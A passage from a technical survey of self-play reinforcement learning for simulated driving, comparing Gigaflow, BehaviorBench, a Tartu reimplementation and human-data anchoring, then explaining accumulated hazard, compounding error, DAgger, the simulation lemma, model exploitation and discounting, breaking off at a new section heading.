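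This is still very far from the average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, that the policy drove between incidents in a separate test. In that test, every vehicle was a copy of the policy. Each world contained 50 copies, all about the size of a car, with reward weights chosen for safe driving, so there were no reckless drivers. The researchers removed the random disturbances to vehicle movement, used CARLA's regular traffic lights, and let the policy act 15 times a second instead of about three. They also made vehicles appear 10 cm larger on each side so that the copies would leave more room. An incident meant a collision or leaving the road, so running a red light didn't count. The average time and distance between incidents imply a speed of about 20 km/h.

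For comparison, the researchers cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers, and one crash of any kind per 24,800 km in a study of ride-hailing in San Francisco. These figures measure different things. The simulated count includes light contacts that nobody would report to the police, which makes the policy look worse, but the simulation had no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers, which makes the policy look much better. The test does show that small errors don't build up into crashes when all the drivers share the same habits. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues present the figure as evidence that the policy is exceptionally robust and that Gigaflow is a robust traffic simulator. It supports the second claim well, but it supports the first only for traffic in which every driver is a careful copy of the same policy.

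### Unfamiliar traffic in BehaviorBench

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested how self-play policies drive among vehicles that are not controlled by copies of themselves. One of the researchers, Eugene Vinitsky, had also worked on Gigaflow. They used PufferDrive, an open simulator that reduces traffic to simple shapes, as Gigaflow does, and runs about 9,000 times faster than nuPlan. They created their test suite, BehaviorBench, partly because they argued that a planner can score well on nuPlan by following its lane and checking for collisions, which makes the score a poor measure of how it deals with other drivers.

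BehaviorBench contains 1,000 difficult scenes from Waymo's recordings and another 1,000 chosen at random. A scene counts as difficult if, for example, many recorded paths cross the path of the test car, or if a collision is often less than three seconds away. The planner under test controls one car, and the rest behave as one of eight kinds of traffic. The score for a scene is zero if the planner causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise, it depends on comfort and on how well the car follows the lane's direction and stays centred.

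The researchers compared five planners:

- The IDM formula above, used as a planner.
- PDM, a rule-based planner that simulates 15 ways of following its lane at different speeds over the next four seconds and chooses the best. It can't change lanes.
- SMART, a network trained to imitate recorded human driving.
- A PPO policy trained by self-play with a simple reward for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road.
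- A hybrid of PDM and the PPO policy.

The table gives their mean scores out of 100 in three of the eight kinds of traffic.

| Planner | Difficult scenes: IDM traffic | Difficult: PPO traffic | Difficult: recorded traffic | Random scenes: IDM traffic | Random: PPO traffic | Random: recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15 | 21 | 12 | 55 | 59 | 51 |
| PDM | 24 | 29 | 21 | 64 | 67 | 57 |
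| SMART | 28 | 33 | 38 | 48 | 48 | 50 |
| PPO | 47 | 60 | 39 | 59 | 64 | 53 |
| Hybrid | 48 | 59 | 42 | 66 | 71 | 61 |

The PPO policy is by far the best of the four basic planners in difficult scenes, where a car often has to drive assertively to make progress. In random scenes, the more cautious PDM beats it. The PPO policy also does best in traffic made up of its own copies, but the scores alone are weak evidence that it has adapted to them, because PDM and even plain IDM also score higher in PPO traffic than in IDM traffic. PPO cars may be easier to drive among, perhaps because they get out of the way.

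The collision rates are more convincing. The researchers trained PPO policies for up to 10¹¹ steps and tested them at intervals on the difficult scenes. The policy with the simple reward caused almost no collisions at any stage when it drove among copies of itself. Among IDM cars, it caused about ten times as many, and the rate fluctuated without steadily improving as training continued. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping, widened the gap. IDM cars mostly follow their lanes and keep their distance, so a policy that collides with them much more often than with its copies has probably come to depend on the copies' reactions.

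The hybrid uses PDM whenever at least one of PDM's 15 candidates is acceptable. If every candidate would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, it switches to the PPO policy. It simulates that policy's most probable actions for one second each, assuming other vehicles keep their current speed and direction, and chooses among them using the benchmark's own scoring rule. The hybrid had the best score in nearly every kind of traffic. On the nuPlan scenes where Gigaflow scored 93.8, the hybrid scored 92.5, PDM 92.1 and the PPO policy 67.2.

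This is a good result for a method that needs much less compute. However, the rules handle only the routine driving, and the learned policy takes over when no safe routine option is left, in situations that are probably the least like its training. The one-second check assumes constant speeds, so it doesn't account for another driver who is about to yield. BehaviorBench also has no traffic lights or stop signs yet, and its pedestrians and cyclists only replay recorded movements.

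### Rebuilding Gigaflow for the streets of Tartu

Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia want to run a self-play policy on a real car in their city. They used PufferDrive to build a system similar to Gigaflow, with a detailed map of 436 km of lanes in Tartu. Each episode takes place in a square 200 metres wide, with 32 road users whose reward weights vary at random, as well as parked cars and pedestrians on fixed paths. They trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. One used the Deep Sets design, which is close to Gigaflow's, and was trained on 630 years of driving. The other was a Transformer, which runs more slowly and was trained on 57 years of driving in about the same time.

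On the three CARLA route sets, the Deep Sets policy scored 30, 27 and 18 and the Transformer scored 29, 17 and 23. Gigaflow had scored 93, 99 and 92. On Waymax, the Deep Sets policy collided in 4.3% of scenes and the Transformer in 2.2%, compared with 0.4% for Gigaflow.

Despite its low CARLA scores, the Transformer collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as often as Gigaflow did. It lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules and failing to finish routes. The researchers watched 117 of its stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, there was no other vehicle the car needed to respond to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it drove on and created a dangerous situation. The researchers hadn't trained it to stop at these signs, because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish them from yield signs and the researchers didn't want the car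 to stop at every yield sign.

They also inspected 110 red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the light changed after the car had crossed the line but before it had fully entered the junction, which CARLA penalises but the training simulator did not. The other 16% were the detours through the oncoming lane described earlier. The reward weights help explain these detours. At the settings used for testing, the penalty is 1 point for crossing the red line and about 0.25 points per second for driving against the lane's direction. If the simulator measures direction relative to the lane the car is in, any detour shorter than about four seconds is penalised less than crossing the line. The weights can't be the whole explanation, because Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights even though its rules for them were, as far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, very similar.

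One test of priority at junctions used 63 scenes in which one car approached on the main road and another on a side road with a yield line. The same policy drove both cars, and they never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. Hiding the yield lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene. The copies evidently have a private convention for which car goes first, based on some other cue, perhaps speed or distance. It works because both cars respond to the cue in the same way. A human driver on the main road would expect to go first. The policy might notice in time that the human isn't slowing down, but tests among copies can't show whether it would.

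Its behaviour towards pedestrians was also inconsistent. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped 14% of the time, drove behind the pedestrian 71% of the time and cut in front 15% of the time.

These policies could drive in CARLA because the researchers randomly multiplied each car's steering and acceleration commands by factors between 0.9 and 1.1 during training and hid the factors from the policy. Gigaflow also varied how its vehicles responded, but gave the policy the values. With hidden factors, the policy can't calculate the exact command for a bend in advance, so it has to steer, observe where the car ends up and correct the error. This method still works in a simulator with different physics. Without the variation, the cars steered too much or too little in CARLA.

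### Varied drivers and human data as remedies

Reward conditioning is meant to stop a policy from relying on one kind of partner. Distelzweig and colleagues consider it an effective solution, mostly because of Gigaflow's results, but they note that Gigaflow needed a lot of training. Designers also have to choose the range of reward weights to train on, so reward conditioning doesn't remove all the work of designing a reward.

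The method produces drivers that behave differently. In the Tartu study, 49% of collisions involved at least one car with a collision weight below 0.1. If the weights are independent and uniform, only 19% of pairs include such a car. Both cars had weights this low in 8% of collisions, compared with 1% of pairs under the same assumption. The weight of the other car made little difference, and Sisask and colleagues suggest that a careful driver has only a limited ability to avoid a careless one.

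But raising the weights doesn't always make a driver safer. In the same study, cars with an off-road weight above 0.25 all left the road about equally often. Distelzweig and colleagues tested aggressive, normal and cautious versions of one conditioned policy among IDM cars. The aggressive version crashed most, but the cautious one crashed slightly more often than the normal one. They think its hesitation in dense traffic provoked some of the collisions.

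Random weights also can't produce every kind of road user. According to *SHRED* (2026), a self-play system that trains vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together, all of Gigaflow's road users share the same vehicle physics model and get their goals in the same way, so its pedestrians move more or less like very small cars. When Gigaflow's team tested how realistic its traffic was, they controlled the pedestrians with a simple rule instead of the policy. *SHRED* gives each type of road user its own physics, rewards and goals.

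Another remedy is to show the policy how people drive. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, did this in two stages. They first trained a small network, the anchor, to imitate a short sample of human driving. They then trained a new policy by self-play with a very simple reward (+1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road) and a penalty for differing from the anchor. The quantity that training minimises is

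L = L_PPO + λ · D(anchor, policy),

where L_PPO is the usual PPO objective, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the situations the policy meets. Suppose the anchor brakes half the time in some situation and accelerates the other half. A policy that brakes 30% of the time gets a divergence of 0.09, while one that brakes only 2% of the time gets 1.27. So the penalty mostly affects policies that almost never do what people often do.

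The table shows results on 10,000 new scenes in which all other road users replayed recorded human movements. A success means reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving used | Training | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Self-play | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | Self-play with anchor | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | Self-play with anchor | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
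| 3 hours | Self-play with anchor | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | Self-play with anchor | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days | Imitation (SMART) | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds but more than doubled how often the car left the road, so overall success stayed the same. This may still be a good trade for safety, since hitting someone is usually worse than running over a kerb, but the headline result leaves out the increase in leaving the road. Using more than half an hour of human data made little further difference to at-fault collisions.

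The remaining collisions also seem to have been milder. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises steeply, was 23% without human data and 2% with it. These figures may be unreliable, because the mean speed change reported for the policy without human data (2.1 metres per second) is too low to be consistent with the shares reported for the same collisions.

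The anchored policy was also slower, taking 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene instead of 3.8. A discounted reward favors fast driving, and imitating people partly corrects this. Imitation may also make the test easier, because a recorded driver was reacting to the car that was originally there, and the replay can't adjust if the policy's car arrives two seconds early. A car that keeps to human timing will therefore have fewer conflicts with the recording, even if real drivers would have adapted to the faster car without trouble. Replayed cars can also hit the policy's car from behind, so the researchers report at-fault collisions separately. Collisions of all kinds fell less, from 2.7% to 2.0% with half an hour of human driving. But anchoring also reduced the collision rate from 1.0% to 0.2% when the policy drove among its own copies, with no recordings involved.

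A larger model of human driving can replace the small anchor. *SPACeR* uses such a model during self-play to signal to the policy how human-like its behaviour is. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, this reference model is SMART, trained on all 500,000 of Waymo's training scenes, and it takes so much compute to run that self-play stopped at 1 billion steps. Cornelisse and colleagues used 20 billion steps and only a tiny part of the human data. *SPACeR* claims results competitive with the best imitation methods. A large reference model should capture more rare human behaviour than half an hour of driving can contain, but each step of self-play takes more compute, so the policy gets less practice.

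### Scale, rewards and partners

Gigaflow did much better than the later systems, and the researchers involved suggest several reasons, one being that it had far more practice. It trained for a trillion steps of 0.3 seconds each, or about 9,500 years of driving. The longest BehaviorBench run, with steps of 0.1 seconds, covered about 320 years, a thirtieth as much. Some of Gigaflow's skills appeared late in training. In a test where road closures forced three streams of traffic into one, all the cars got through reliably only at the end of the full run. The flat collision rates in BehaviorBench therefore don't rule out that ten or thirty times more training would help.

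The amount of driving experience alone doesn't determine how often a policy collides. In the Tartu study, the Transformer had less than a tenth of the Deep Sets policy's experience and collided half as often on Waymax. The two networks also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of experience.

Reward design accounts for most of the Tartu policies' poor CARLA scores. A policy with no incentive to stop at stop signs will not learn to, however long it trains. Rewards probably also explain much of the difference on nuPlan between Gigaflow, which scored 93.8, and the simple PPO policy, which scored 67.2. The PPO policy had no incentive to drive smoothly and got 39 out of 100 for comfort, compared with Gigaflow's 96. Rewards explain the collisions with unfamiliar cars less well, since the more detailed reward in BehaviorBench made that gap larger.

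The variety of partners seems the more likely explanation for those collisions. Cornelisse and colleagues found a similar effect in the opposite direction. Policies that trained only against recorded human traffic caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with such traffic, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenes with their own copies. Each policy did best with the partners it had trained with. However, the Tartu policies also trained among drivers with random weights, and among Waymax's IDM cars they still collided five to ten times as often as Gigaflow.

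The benefits of varied partners and scale may depend on each other, which would explain these results. More practice with identical partners would mostly refine conventions that only those partners share, and learning to drive with varied partners would take a lot of practice because there is much more to learn. Only Gigaflow had both in large amounts, and its scores in IDM traffic passed those of earlier planners as training went on. This explanation is a guess, since the systems differ in many other ways. A good test would be to train a policy for as long as Gigaflow, but with one fixed set of reward weights, and test it at intervals in IDM traffic. If collisions with IDM cars still kept falling, scale would be the better explanation.

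None of these comparisons involves a real road. Gigaflow and BehaviorBench tested their policies only in simulation, and Cornelisse and colleagues say it is an open question how far their results carry over to on-road driving. Sisask and colleagues want to use their policies in a real car, but judge that the policies still collide and leave the road too often. Their simulation also gives the policy the exact positions of the nearest 63 objects within 100 metres, even those behind a wall. They plan to add hidden objects and detection errors to the training before a policy drives in Tartu.

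## How errors and accident risk grow with time

A failure rate that looks low for a short scene can be very high over a day's driving. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars on nine-second scenes from Waymo's recordings. About 0.5% of the cars that needed to move collided in each scene, or about one crash per 30 minutes of driving.

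Running for longer can lead to errors or accidents in three ways. Even if the chance of failure at each moment stays the same, the total chance grows over a long drive (accumulated hazard). A small error can put the machine in an unfamiliar state, where it makes larger ones (compounding error). And a planner that relies on an imperfect model of the world tends to pick the plans that the model overrates (model exploitation). These problems follow different mathematics and have different remedies, although people often treat them as one.

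### Accumulated hazard

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of failing at every decision, and failures are independent. It gets through one decision with probability 1 − p and through n decisions with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A planner that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If p is one in a million, the chance of a failure is about 3.5% in one hour and 51% in 20 hours. The car in the earlier example runs for 5,000 hours, so we would expect about 180 failures.

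The same arithmetic gives the reliability a car needs. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues cite a rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States. At an average of 40 km/h, that is one crash per 20,000 hours, or per 720 million decisions. Their own simulated cars crashed once in about 18,000 decisions, 40,000 times as often. The San Francisco figure of one crash of any kind per 24,800 km is probably a fairer comparison. At the same speed, that is one crash per 22 million decisions or so, and the simulated cars crashed about 1,200 times as often.

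Stating these probabilities per decision is only a convenience. Most crashes result from a second or more of bad driving rather than a single bad decision lasting a tenth of a second. If engineers doubled the decision rate and the car drove exactly as before, p would halve.

The assumption of independence causes more serious problems, because a policy's chance of failing depends on the situation, and the same situation can last for minutes or come back every day. Unfamiliar traffic raised the collision rate about tenfold in tests by Distelzweig and colleagues, so a car that spends an hour in such traffic is at higher risk for the whole hour. In the work by Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, roundabouts made up 15% of the scenes with the highest collision rates. When the researchers placed the goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, so the cars had to turn round, the share that reached their goals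 fell from 100% to 53.5% and the collision rate rose from zero to 10%.

Clustering changes which cars fail and how easily a test can find the failures. It doesn't change the expected number of failures, which is the sum of the individual chances whether or not they are independent. In a fleet where every car has a p of one in a million, a one-hour test of 50 cars has an 83% chance of producing at least one failure. If the average p is the same but all the risk falls on the 1% of cars whose route includes a junction that the policy handles badly, almost all of those cars will fail within the hour, but a test of 50 randomly chosen cars has only a 39% chance of including one of them.

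All the cars in a fleet may also run the same policy, so a change such as new road markings can raise the risk for thousands of them at the same time. The formula above then estimates each car's risk well enough but badly underestimates the chance of many crashes at once.

### Compounding error and DAgger

Hazard accumulates over time even when a machine's errors have no lasting effect. Compounding error occurs when one mistake makes the next more likely. Researchers have studied it most in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, a network uses recordings of an expert to learn to predict the expert's actions from the expert's observations. The network trains only on states the expert reached, so when it drives by itself, a small steering error can take the vehicle into a state the expert never encountered.

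Ross and Bagnell proved a bound on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Let every step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's in the states that the expert visits. Over H steps, the expected total cost J satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + εH².

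One factor of H arises because the policy can make its first mistake at any of the H steps. The other arises because a policy that never recovers from that mistake can incur the maximum loss at every remaining step.

An example by Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues cite, shows that such growth can happen. A program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before it, and is wrong with probability ε if the previous item was right. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 items, the program makes one mistake on average if someone corrects each item before it predicts the next. If it continues from its own uncorrected output, Kääriäinen's formula gives an average of about 284 mistakes.

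Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and a policy learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The policy performs the task, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the program keeps the policy that does best in validation.

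The policy now practises on states that its own mistakes lead to. For the best policy in the sequence, the bound becomes, apart from a constant,

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uεH.

Here ε is the learner's error rate on the states it visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The table compares the two bounds for ε = 0.001 and u = 5.

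| Steps H | Time at ten steps a second | Highest possible cost | Cloning bound, εH² | DAgger bound, uεH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 seconds | 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 36,000 | 1 hour | 36,000 | 1,296,000 | 180 |

Once H reaches 1/ε, which here takes less than two minutes, the quadratic bound allows failure at every step and is no longer useful. The linear bound remains useful for much longer, but only if u is small, so DAgger helps most with errors that someone could still correct. A car that has drifted 20 centimetres can easily steer back, but if it has gone over a cliff, even the best driver can't recover, so u can be as large as H and the growth is quadratic again.

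Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so that a kart can fall off anywhere. The policy steered from small images of the game, and a person supplied the labels. With behaviour cloning, the number of falls per lap did not decrease as the person recorded more laps, because the laps were much alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data contained no examples of getting away from one.

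In DAgger, an unfinished policy has to control the machine while an expert labels its mistakes, which is dangerous in a real car. Simulation avoids this danger. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, used self-play to train a teacher that knows exact positions, then had it label the states reached by a student that sees only images. They adapted the students to real camera images and tested them in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes. Behaviour cloning scored 18.6, DAgger with a single learning car 30.1, and DAgger with the student controlling every car 33.2. In the simpler training simulator, cloning stopped improving at about 100 million steps, while DAgger kept improving. Even the best of these students covered only 49% of its route on average in HUGSIM, so training on its own states solved only one of its problems. The teacher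 can also react to a car that the student can't see, which no amount of labelling can teach the student to do.

Reinforcement learning in a simulator also trains a policy on the states that its own actions lead to. This may be why Gigaflow's cars could drive for years among copies of themselves without small errors building up into crashes. This protection weakens if a real car reaches states that the simulator never produced.

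### How pessimistic the bounds are

The quadratic bound describes the worst case, and later work has shown that cloning can do better. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more when it gives the expert's action less probability. They proved that the policy's shortfall in reward relative to the expert grows only linearly with H when the expert always acts the same way in the same state and the policy uses one network for all time steps. If the total reward for the task also has a fixed limit, the shortfall doesn't grow with H.

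Foster and colleagues analyze whole demonstrations instead of single steps. A policy that would depart from the expert in one run out of a hundred will probably disagree with at least one of a few hundred demonstrations, however long each one lasts. Enough demonstrations therefore limit the chance of any departure during a run, and a run with a departure can fall short of the expert by at most H. When they trained policies to copy experts in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the shortfall did not increase with task length. The proof assumes that the network can represent the expert exactly, which no one can guarantee for a human driver.

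Steering and motor commands make the problem harder because they vary continuously, so a policy almost never copies them exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for some smooth and stable systems, any simple, smooth policy learned by imitation can have an error that grows exponentially with H. If the system may be unstable, no method can rule out exponential growth without interacting with the system. These results also describe worst cases, and the walking task showed no such growth even though its actions are continuous.

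Whether errors grow depends largely on what happens to a deviation after it appears. Suppose a car is e metres off its intended path, each step multiplies this deviation by ρ, and the policy adds a new error of δ:

next deviation = ρe + δ.

Suppose a car's policy makes the same error, δ = 1 centimetre, at every step in three cases. If steering removes a tenth of the deviation at each step (ρ = 0.9), the car never gets more than 10 centimetres off its path, however long it drives. If nothing corrects the deviation (ρ = 1), it reaches 3 metres after 300 steps, or 30 seconds. If each step enlarges the deviation by 2% (ρ = 1.02), the formula gives 190 metres after the same 300 steps.

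Control theorists call a system incrementally stable if nearby paths converge. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) uses a version of this property in which the largest single control error limits how far the paths deviate. For some stable systems, *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (2021) proves that the number of demonstrations needed grows more slowly than the length of the task. Engineers can also build in stability. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a robot arm becomes incrementally stable if the policy outputs only target positions and a conventional controller moves the arm to them.

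The stability that action chunking assumes may not hold throughout a real task. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested it on 12 simulated tasks for robot arms, such as picking up a can or hanging up a tool. Goyal added a small error to one action, as large as the policy's typical error, and compared the arm's later movement with an undisturbed run. In one version the arm carried out its remaining planned actions, and in the other the policy chose a new action at every step. In both versions, the error clearly shrank only in rare states, and replanning seldom made a clearly growing error clearly shrink.

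However, the growth was mild. When the arm replayed human demonstrations, the median rates for three of the tasks were between 0.009 and 0.017 per step, so an error grew by 24% to 50% over the 24 steps measured. The results for most states were inconclusive. Goyal also found that most of the growth comes early, so extending these rates over a longer period would overestimate the error. The measurements suggest that engineers should test for stability instead of assuming it, especially where an arm touches objects. A car that follows a lane with a good steering controller is probably closer to the first case in the calculation above.

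### Errors in a model or simulator

A similar quadratic term appears when a policy is evaluated in an imperfect simulator. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, limits how far the value of a policy in the simulator can differ from its value in the real world. Suppose that each reward lies between 0 and 1, that the simulator's rewards are off by at most ε_R, and that its probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most ε_T, summed over all states. Then

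|V_real − V_simulated| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

At each step, the simulator puts up to ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong states. Each such mistake can affect all later rewards, which total up to 1/(1 − γ), and it can happen at each of the roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps that matter. Reward errors do less damage because they don't change where the machine goes next.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this counts the same probability more than once. After enough steps, the lemma allows the simulator to misplace more than 100% of it. They instead follow how much of the real and simulated distributions still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives each step, which leads to the bound

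|V_real − V_simulated| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

The table shows both bounds as a share of the highest possible value, for a simulator with perfect rewards and ε_T = 0.01.

| γ | Horizon at ten steps a second | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 second | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| 0.99 | 10 seconds | 50% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 100 seconds | 500% | 83% |

The original bound is meaningless in the last row, since an error can't exceed the highest possible value. The new bound always stays below 100%, but a bound of 83% still allows large errors.

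Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches the new bound, so no one can improve it without further assumptions. In one world, a machine receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the other, each step also carries a chance of ε_T/2 of moving the machine into a state with no reward and no exit. This is like a driving simulator that leaves out a small chance of an irreversible crash. The overlap after t steps is (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, which is also the probability of surviving t steps with that hazard. The worst kind of model error is therefore a missing hazard. Most simulator errors are less harmful. For example, if a car brakes slightly less than predicted, it can usually detect this and brake harder.

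### Planning against a learned model

The simulation lemma bounds how much one policy's value can differ between the model and the real world. Planning is riskier because the planner also uses the model to choose its policy. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the wrong model can fall short of the truly best policy by twice the lemma's error, because the model may underestimate the value of the truly best policy and overestimate the value of the one the planner chooses.

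The second of these errors grows with the amount of search. Suppose 100 candidate manoeuvres are all equally good, and the model's score for each contains an independent random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The manoeuvre with the highest score is then overrated by about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 candidates, this rises to about 3.9. The extra search raises the chosen plan's score without improving the plan. Training a policy inside a learned model has the same effect over millions of updates. If the model wrongly predicts that a car can pass through a narrow gap, the policy will learn to head for that gap.

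One response is to use short rollouts, which start from a state that really occurred and simulate only a few steps. With ε_T = 0.01, the model can misplace at most 2.5% of the probability after five steps, but up to 39% after 100. Short rollouts need a value function to estimate what happens after they end, and the planner can exploit errors in that function too.

Another response is to train several models on the same data, usually called an ensemble, and see where they disagree. The planner can then subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

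score = average predicted return − κ × disagreement,

where κ sets how cautious it is. Suppose five models all predict a return of 10 for one manoeuvre, while their predictions for another average 12 with a standard deviation of 4. With κ = 1, the first scores 10 and the second only 8. This works if the models disagree wherever they are wrong. If the data contain no icy roads, all five may confidently predict normal braking on ice, and the penalty will be close to zero. A large κ has its own cost, because the planner will avoid safe manoeuvres that happen to be unusual.

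*Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how much an agent's performance depends on its training data. The researchers trained agents on sequences generated by a learned world model, a network that predicts how the game will continue. They hoped that the randomness in these sequences would prepare an agent for new opponents. An agent trained against only one standard opponent beat that opponent by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1, but lost by 14.3 to 0.7 to an agent trained the same way with self-play. The loss was probably due more to a lack of variety in training than to exploitation of particular errors. None of the responses above would have added more varied opponents.

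### Learning values over long horizons

A learned value function can accumulate errors over time even without a model of the world. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) studies this in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. Many such methods learn a Q function, which estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. They train it by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate towards the next reward plus the function's own estimate one step later. If the later estimate is too high, the earlier one becomes too high as well, and the error can pass back to the first step.

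The researchers isolated this effect in a task that works like a combination lock. In each of up to 4,096 states, the agent has to choose the correct action out of two, and any mistake sends it back to the first state. One version of the method learned from estimates one step later. The other added up the rewards over 64 steps and used the estimate at the end of them, so errors passed back through 1/64 as many links. The one-step version got worse much faster as the lock became longer. Both versions fitted their training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, and the errors were larger at states further from the end. Larger networks and slower learning helped little.

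Park and colleagues then tested four standard methods on four difficult simulated robot tasks, such as moving eight cubes in sequence or steering a humanoid through a giant maze. They collected up to a billion recorded steps for each task, a thousand times the usual amount, and made sure that the data covered the required skills. No method solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the cubes. A network 35 times as large didn't solve the cube task either.

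Shortening the horizon helped considerably. In the paper's own method, SHARSA, a high-level policy proposes several intermediate goals, a value function picks the best, and a low-level policy copies recorded behaviour to reach it. SHARSA was the only method that made real progress on all four tasks, though it didn't master them all. It relies on the recorded behaviour being nearly optimal over short stretches. These results don't carry over directly to self-play drivers, which continually collect new experience and usually combine estimates over many steps.

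Shortening the horizon can also discard information the planner needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that training on segments of fixed length can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. For example, two lanes might look the same and give the same rewards for ten seconds before one ends at a wall. A program that compares only five-second segments from the start of each lane can't identify the safe one, however many segments it has.

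### Discounting and late harm

A discount factor can give a crash into the wall very little weight even when the training data include it. In the earlier example, with γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crash 30 seconds ahead has only about 5% of its full weight. Cornelisse and colleagues used these settings for their human-like drivers, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. Under this objective alone, arriving at a goal in four seconds instead of five adds 0.064 to the return, while a certain crash 30 seconds from now subtracts only 0.049. Their episodes lasted just 15 seconds, so the policy would not have encountered such a crash in training anyway.

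Lobel and Parr point out that discounting future rewards by γ at each step is equivalent to assuming that the episode ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. At γ = 0.99, the policy acts as if the episode had a 1% chance of ending every tenth of a second. That is about seven million times the human crash rate calculated above.

This does little harm in most driving, because the horizon moves with the car, but it matters for choices that a machine can't undo. For example, a delivery drone may need a minute to fly home. When it has just enough charge left to get back, the crash that will follow if it carries on is at least a minute away, so the planner gives it about 0.2% of its full weight. By the time the planner gives the crash much weight, the drone can no longer reach home.

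Raising γ to 0.999 increases the weight of a crash 30 seconds ahead from 5% to 74%. But in the table for the simulation lemma, the same change increases the worst-case effect of a small model error from 33% to 83%. The return also becomes noisier because it depends on more events unrelated to the present action, so the policy needs more experience to learn which actions were good. OpenAI Five did benefit from longer horizons, but the gains shrank as the horizon grew, and it had an exact simulator and an enormous amount of practice.

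Engineers can avoid some of this trade-off by using longer time steps. With steps of 0.3 seconds, as in Gigaflow's training, 30 seconds is 100 steps, and γ = 0.99 gives a crash 30 seconds ahead 37% of its full weight. However, the car then reacts less often. Engineers can also apply the penalty as soon as the system commits to a dangerous course, for example when the drone flies too far to return. This allows a short horizon, but only for dangers they have anticipated. For a car, it seems sensible to choose a horizon that covers the longest manoeuvre it can't safely abandon, such as overtaking on a two-lane road, and to use explicit rules for slower dangers such as an emptying battery.

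## Stating safety as a reward or a constraint

Better planning makes a machine safer only if its objective gives harm enough weight. If the reward omits some harm, the planner has no incentive to avoid it. The simulated cars that bypassed red stop lines, for example, had no penalty in their reward for being in the junction on red. If the penalty is too small, a skilled planner will cause the harm whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty takes away. A penalty that is too small is harder to notice than a missing one, because the reward does include a penalty and the policy may look careful in ordinary traffic.

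### The crash risk that a reward accepts

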